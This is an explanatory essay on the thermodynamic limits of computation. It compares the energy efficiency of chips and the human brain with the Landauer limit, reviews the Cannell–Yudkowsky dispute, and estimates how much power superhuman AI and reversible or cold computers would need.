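Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become without reversible computing. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

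energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × CV² per wire)

One estimate of the energy efficiency of an ideal future chip starts with a plausible range for each quantity involved. For example, a 4-bit operation would take between 30 and 3,000 switches, and each switch would use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A computer then drew random combinations from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of 5 in either direction.

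At that ceiling, an operation on a conventional chip would still use 74,000 times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors save energy by shortening the wires, but transistors are shrinking slowly. A "3-nanometre" process spaces its transistor gates about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used expects 38 nanometres by 2037.

In 2023 the ceiling was about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The ceiling is about 190 times the R200's peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. These figures understate the improvement between the two chips, because Ho and colleagues converted the H100's 16-bit operations into 4-bit ones by assuming that each is worth 16, and real chips usually gain less than that from lower precision.

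A comparison at 16 bits avoids this problem. Sharma lists Nvidia's B200, from 2024, at 4 × 10¹² sparse operations per joule, or about 2 × 10¹² dense ones. The H100's figure was 1.4 × 10¹², so efficiency rose by about 40%, leaving the B200 a factor of about 145 below the ceiling. According to Sharma, the R200 doesn't clearly beat the B200 on peak operations per joule, because its power rose too. Nvidia's claimed gains come from moving data more efficiently. If chips kept doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, the recent trend for graphics processors, they would reach the ceiling in the 2040s.

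The ceiling doesn't apply to reversible chips, but making up for their slowness with extra chips would be expensive at 2023 prices. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If a reversible version cost the same and ran at half the speed, a buyer would spend an extra $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500, half the electricity bill.

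### The brain's energy per signal

A human brain uses about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cold air outside the head doesn't lower the limit. The brain has to release its heat through the blood and skull, as the physicist Jess Riedel pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). The brain's power would therefore pay for at most

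20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) = 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical impulse down a long, branching fibre that passes the signal on through a thousand or more synapses. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one impulse a second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic event, or about 7 × 10⁷ times the Landauer limit.

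Some researchers think the brain performs more operations than this, because synapses also change their strength and the branches of a neuron combine incoming signals in complicated ways. Sharma's central estimate is 10¹⁶ operations a second. Each operation would then use 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 7 × 10⁵ times the Landauer limit.

In 1982 Bennett estimated that a larger unit, the whole nerve impulse, dissipates about 10¹¹ kT, which fits the other figures reasonably well. At body temperature this is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, so 20 watts would power about 5 × 10¹⁰ impulses a second, or one every two seconds from each neuron. Dividing an impulse's energy among a thousand synapses gives 10⁸ kT per synaptic event.

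Bennett attributed the inefficiency of neurons to their size. The machinery that copies DNA and builds proteins works on single molecules and comes fairly close to the Landauer limit, dissipating 20 to 100 kT, or about 30 to 140 times the limit, for each letter or amino acid it adds. A nerve impulse uses about a billion times as much energy as one of these steps.

Long-distance signalling may explain much of the difference. Sharma, citing a 2021 analysis by Levy and Calvert, says that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication and only about 5% to computation. If this split applied to the whole 20 watts, computation would use 1 watt, and the gap per event would shrink twentyfold, to about 3 × 10⁶ at 10¹⁴ events a second. Lee and Bruck claim instead that most of the brain's energy fuels computation. But they support this by dividing 20 watts by an assumed 10¹⁸ operations a second, which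 cannot show how much of the energy goes to communication.

The assumed number of synaptic events per second even determines whether the brain uses less energy per event than a chip uses per operation. At 10¹⁴ events a second, the R200 at its peak uses a fifth as much energy per operation as the brain uses per synaptic event. At 10¹⁶, it uses 20 times as much. Neither ratio shows which would use less energy for a given task, because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to replace a synaptic event.

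### Carlsmith's limit method

Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. One of his four approaches, the limit method, starts from the brain's maximum of 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If one operation can replace whatever the brain does for each bit it erases, 7 × 10²¹ operations a second are enough to match the brain.

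Carlsmith also calculated that an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's power could perform about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second if each erases only 8 bits, and about 10¹⁹ if each erases 512, as in current multiplier designs. These lower figures bound the brain's computing needs only if its operations resemble a computer's.

The weak step is inferring a limit on operations from a limit on erasures. Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but a reversible process could do a lot of computing for each erased bit. Carlsmith compares this inference to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in an old one. If every brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds, 100,000 bricks are enough, but only if the old bridge is made of brick.

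Several experts thought the brain probably erases at least one bit for each useful operation. Riedel argued that perception has to discard information. Trillions of photons reach the eye from a flying rock, and the brain reduces them to a decision to dodge left or right. Jared Kaplan, a physicist then at Johns Hopkins University, expected roughly one erasure per operation in most computing systems. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested that brains may have relied on reversible operations from the start if useful ones were available to evolution early on.

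The evidence from the brain's hardware is stronger. In *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Kaplan doubted that anything so large and warm could compute close to reversibly. Neurons boost their signals above the noise and rely on chemicals diffusing between cells, and both processes waste energy. A molecule of ATP, which supplies most of a cell's energy, releases about 25 kT when used. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules for the equivalent of one arithmetic operation, which would limit the brain to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

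But that argument doesn't need Landauer's principle, as Carlsmith recognised. It derives a lower bound on the energy of an operation directly from the energy of biological parts. Kaplan thought the true amount of computation in the brain was so far below the Landauer bound that the principle hardly seemed relevant. He compared the method to using the world's population to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. But he found it useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

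Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The 10¹⁵ figure comes mainly from counting synaptic events and estimating the arithmetic needed to imitate them.

### Why two recent estimates differ by a factor of 500,000

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, conclude that the brain's computing uses 1.26 times the Landauer limit, while Sharma puts the brain about six orders of magnitude above it. The papers use the same physics, and three assumptions account for the difference.

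| | Sharma | Ma and Guo | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁶ | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 624 |
| Bits erased per operation | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Power | 20 W | 3 W | 6.7 |
| Energy as a multiple of the limit at 310 K | 670,000 | 1.26 | 530,000 |

Ma and Guo count only the energy the brain uses for computing and communication, though including body heat and cell maintenance would also be defensible. Their number of operations is much harder to defend. They simulated small networks of neurons, estimated how many distinct firing patterns such networks could store, and scaled this up to a memory of 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes for the whole brain. The highest earlier estimate they cite is 10¹⁵ bytes. To turn memory into computing power, they assumed that the brain repeatedly works through all of its memory, which their figures imply it does about 20 times a second.

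Ma and Guo also give a conservative estimate of the brain's memory, 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Using this figure in the same calculation raises the result from 1.26 to about 1,100 times the limit. The 128-bit figure is also doubtful because it counts the two 64-bit inputs to a high-precision arithmetic operation, which nothing in the brain is known to perform.

The conclusion also fits badly with what neuroscientists know about the energy of nerve impulses. If an impulse dissipates 10¹¹ kT and the brain runs at 1.26 times the limit, each impulse has to erase about 10¹¹ bits. And if 95% of the 3 watts goes on communication, as Levy and Calvert's split implies, only 0.15 watts remain for computation, far less than the 2.37 watts that Ma and Guo calculate as the minimum. Most of the erasures would therefore have to happen during communication. Ma and Guo treat the closeness to the limit as support for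 their model, but staying above the limit shows only that the second law doesn't rule the model out, which would also be true of a model in which the brain computes a million times less.

Sharma's figure has a weakness in the other direction, because it compares whole operations with single bits, which Sharma acknowledges are not strictly comparable. If replacing one of the brain's operations took an 8-bit digital multiplication, which erases about 512 bits, the brain would use only about 1,300 times the minimum for a conventional circuit doing the same work. That ratio is based on the bits the digital circuit would erase, and the number a synapse itself erases is unknown. The forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is part of a dispute that is partly about how many bits a synapse's work is equivalent to.

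## The arguments: what the gap implies for minds far beyond human capacity

If the brain is far less efficient than physics allows, hardware could one day do far more thinking than the brain on the same power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting graphics processors, replied that the brain is already close to the practical limit, which would leave little room for a sudden leap in hardware. They disagree more about which limit to compare the brain with than about how much energy it uses.

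### Half a million times the limit, or close to it

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's argument, which contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that may be close to 100% efficient. Yudkowsky blamed the brain's inefficiency on neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before they can fire again. If a 20-watt brain used 500,000 times the Landauer minimum for each one-bit erasure, it would perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ erasures a second, which is near the high end of estimates of the brain's activity.

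Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) explains why the size of the efficiency gap matters for forecasts. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, chips could still improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the usual rate of progress, and AI that designed its own hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve.

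Cannell's estimate starts with reliability, which depends on the height of the energy barrier protecting a bit. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) fails roughly once in 50 attempts, and a barrier of 1 eV about once in 6 × 10¹⁶. Cannell takes 1 eV as the energy of a reliable bit, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 56 times the Landauer limit.

He then adds the energy used by the wires, treating each wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each dissipating up to 1 eV to pass on a bit. At 10 bits a second per fibre, all the brain's wiring would dissipate about 1 watt.

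Synapses need more energy per operation because they are analogue and represent a number by a quantity of ions. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses multiply signals to about 8 bits, which means telling 256 levels apart. The random variation in a count of N ions is about √N, so this takes roughly 256², or 65,536 ions. Cannell uses about 100,000, at 0.1 eV each. One operation then takes 10,000 eV, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second take 0.16 to 1.6 watts. Wires and synapses together need 1.2 to 2.6 watts, so on these assumptions the 10 watts that Cannell assigns to the brain is within a factor of ten of the minimum.

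But 10,000 eV is about 540,000 times the Landauer limit at body temperature, which is almost exactly Yudkowsky's factor. The match is partly a coincidence, because Cannell and Yudkowsky start from different numbers of operations. Still, Cannell thinks the kind of energy use that Yudkowsky counts as waste is necessary.

Yudkowsky pressed this point in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). About 10,000 molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and the cell then has to pump them back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates its own strength, which takes precision. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why doing so takes so many molecules.

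The energy of an 8-bit multiplication depends heavily on how a machine performs it:

| Method | Energy at 300 K | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase only the two 8-bit inputs, at the limit | 0.29 eV | 16 |
| Erase 512 bits, as in current digital designs, at the limit | 9.2 eV | 512 |
| Erase 512 bits at 1 eV each | 512 eV | 29,000 |
| Use 100,000 ions at 0.1 eV each | 10,000 eV | 560,000 |

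Cannell thinks digital circuits lose most of their advantage at 8 bits once the wires between their transistors are included. His result is also very sensitive to precision. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and 5 bits would take only about 1,000 ions. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but expects the precise ones to account for most of the average energy.

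### Energy in a signal and energy lost as heat

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil accepted that reliable bits need high energy barriers but denied that a machine must turn the barrier's energy into heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank for the 1 eV figure. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank assumes in that part of the paper that the machine throws away all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit. Frank later explains that a machine can recover some of that energy.

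Cannell correctly answered that conventional computers dissipate all of this energy. He also claimed that kT ln 2 is the minimum only for erasures that take unlimited time or fail half the time. He was right about time, as the laser experiment with the bead showed. But he had the failure rate backwards, since kT ln 2 is the minimum for a fully reliable erasure.

DaemonicSigil's objection about wires was that moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell agreed that light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss, but considered optical parts too large for short connections on a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future.

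Cannell's figure of 1 eV per nanometre describes today's chips fairly well. With the capacitance of ordinary chip wires, a signal at 0.7 volts uses 0.6 eV per nanometre. At 0.1 volts, the lowest level that Ho and colleagues considered practical, it would use about 0.012 eV per nanometre, an eighth of his figure for unreliable signals. His estimate is therefore not a firm limit for conventional wires either.

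Another counterexample from the prize discussion was a coaxial cable, which carries bits using less energy than Cannell's model allows. Cannell replied that such cables are far too thick for a chip or a brain. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, reported becoming "much more skeptical" and judged the wire model "likely invalid". The organiser, a self-described layman on the physics, still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

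When another commenter complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" was misleading, Cannell called the criticism fair and agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", which he said was nearly always what he meant. He argued that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, because pumping ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with an exotic reversible machine. That doesn't follow, because a comparison with the Landauer limit can include the energy used to pump ions, whatever type of machine the alternative is.

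Cannell's narrower claim has some independent support. At the efficiency ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second would take 2.1 watts. If that many operations can replace a brain, the best conventional chips would be about nine times as efficient as the brain, not a million times. Even without a ceiling, a millionfold improvement would take 54 years at the recent rate of one doubling every 2.7 years.

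AI could still improve rapidly despite a limit on hardware efficiency, because a system could find better algorithms or its owners could buy more chips. Cannell expects only modest gains from algorithms because evolution optimised the brain's learning methods along with its hardware, but he concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative".

### When a machine can draw megawatts

Human brains are limited to the energy a body can supply, but data centres are not. A commenter called Habryka objected to Cannell that a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory". Cannell agreed that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level systems, but thought it would constrain anything able to overpower humanity. He supposed that this would take the equivalent of 10 billion brains, which at 10 kilowatts each would need 100 terawatts, about 20 times his upper figure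 for the world's power production. Another reply in the thread suggested that 10 million brains' worth would probably be enough, which would need 100 gigawatts.

Electricity is also cheap compared with wages. A participant in the prize discussion noted that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less per hour in electricity than the local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

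Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy is a far more serious barrier. They estimate the power of an artificial superintelligence by multiplying four quantities:

power of one brain × inefficiency of computers relative to brains × number of people to outperform × margin of superiority

The estimate multiplies a human brain's 12 watts by the gap of 2.7 × 10¹³, by 8 billion people and by a margin of 3, chosen because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Outperforming all of humanity by that margin would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. For a single person, the figure is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

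Almost everything depends on the second quantity. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in molecular and cellular detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts and more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and run about 30,000 times too slowly. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, not the 9 × 10⁸ that they print, so their final figures are four times too high on their own assumptions.)

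This measures how much energy it takes to imitate a brain's biology on a computer, which may be far more than it takes to think as well as a brain. By the same method, a pocket calculator would seem to need a supercomputer, since simulating all its electrons is very hard. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation. Even with the thousandfold saving they allow for leaving out biological detail, and with the arithmetic corrected, one human-level mind running at normal speed would need 81 gigawatts.

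The world's data centres together use less than that. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, 2026) puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, for all computing, not just AI. Yet by late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Matching people at some of their hardest intellectual work therefore takes far less energy than simulating the brain in detail.

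Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, repeat the 2023 estimate and argue that even the largest supercomputer "does not yet approximate human intelligence". They point out that many tasks people find easy are still extremely hard for machines. This is reason to doubt that current systems have the full range of human abilities, but it doesn't show that the missing abilities would take thousands of times more energy.

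The 8.2 billion human brains alive today use about 165 gigawatts, three times as much as data centres, but the gap is closing. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports a newer IEA projection that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but total use keeps rising because people give AI more tasks, and more demanding ones.

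### How many minds a gigawatt could run

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power plant. The table shows how many brain-equivalents that much power could run. A brain-equivalent is enough computing to match one human brain, given the right software.

| Assumption | Power for each | Number per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannell's estimate for GPUs | 1 kW | 10⁶ |
| As efficient as a human brain | 20 W | 5 × 10⁷ |
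| Ceiling for conventional chips, 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second | 2.1 W | 4.7 × 10⁸ |
| Landauer limit, 10¹⁶ erasures a second | 2.87 × 10⁻⁵ W | 3.5 × 10¹³ |

The first row reflects a shortage of memory. Cannell estimated that a GPU from 2021 could perform as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A brain-sized network would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs, which together could run 1,000 copies of it at once.

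None of these numbers is a forecast, and the last is an upper bound only if a brain-equivalent needs 10¹⁶ erasures a second. That number would fall to 7 × 10¹⁰ if each of 10¹⁶ operations a second erased 512 bits, and it would rise if a machine could do the same job with fewer than 10¹⁶ erasures a second.

Even the first row undermines the claim that the brain's efficiency rules out superhuman machines. A million human-level workers who share what they learn could accomplish far more than any one person, without any improvement in hardware. The harder constraint is the supply of chips. Cannell estimated in 2023 that a data centre with a million GPUs would cost more than $100 billion, but the IEA reports that five technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025.

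The same power could instead make fewer minds think faster. Cannell calculated that a brain-like machine running a million times faster than a brain would draw about 10 megawatts. A gigawatt could run 100 of them, each doing a year's thinking in 32 seconds. But Cannell also calculated that a brain-sized machine drawing 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the Sun unless something cooled it. Spreading the machine out would make it easier to cool, but the longer wires would slow its signals and use more energy.

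### What reversible machines would change

A reversible machine could go beyond the last row of the table because it wouldn't have to erase a bit at every operation. It would still have to erase some information. For example, a mind with a finite memory has to discard old data as new data arrives. But at the Landauer limit, erasing a billion bits a second at 300 kelvin takes only 3 × 10⁻¹² watts.

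Cannell objects to reversible computers mainly because they are large, slow and sensitive to noise. A conventional chip removes small disturbances every time it resets a signal. A reversible one lets them build up until a separate process corrects them, and correction erases information. The minimum energy for this is small if errors are rare. If one operation in a million flips a bit at random, the errors carry about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits of information per operation, so removing them takes at least 1/47,000 of the energy needed to erase one bit per operation. A real correction circuit would use more, since it has to check for errors even when there are none, then erase the results of those checks.

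Speed and hardware would be more severe limits. With adiabatic circuits, a thousandfold energy saving takes at least 1,000 times as many devices, each running at least 1,000 times slower. This tradeoff only makes sense if the devices are very cheap or last a very long time. It also suits a large population of slow minds better than one fast mind, because extra devices can't speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

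Cold surroundings would help any machine that erases bits. As a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* explained, refrigeration uses at least as much energy as it saves at the Landauer limit, but a naturally cold place needs no refrigeration. At 3 kelvin in deep space, the limit is a hundredth of its value at room temperature. However, only radiation can carry heat away in a vacuum, and cold objects radiate very weakly. To shed one gigawatt at 3 kelvin, a machine would need a radiating surface about a third larger than the Earth's.

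### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, applied this reasoning to the far future. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands, approaching about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. They calculated that a civilisation could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures if it saved its energy until then. They suggested that astronomers may see no sign of aliens because advanced civilisations are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool.

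In a 2019 comment on the paper, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed Sandberg and colleagues' assumption that a computer can get rid of entropy only by releasing heat into the background radiation. They pointed out that any system below its maximum entropy can absorb one bit of entropy for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the background. For example, a machine can clear a random bit by swapping it with a bit of blank memory, which needn't release any heat.

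The universe still contains enormous reservoirs of this kind, so a civilisation can use them now and gains nothing by waiting. Bennett and colleagues allow that in the distant future, when those reservoirs are gone, the background may be the only place left to put entropy. Until then, waiting can even waste capacity, because stars use some of it up as they burn.
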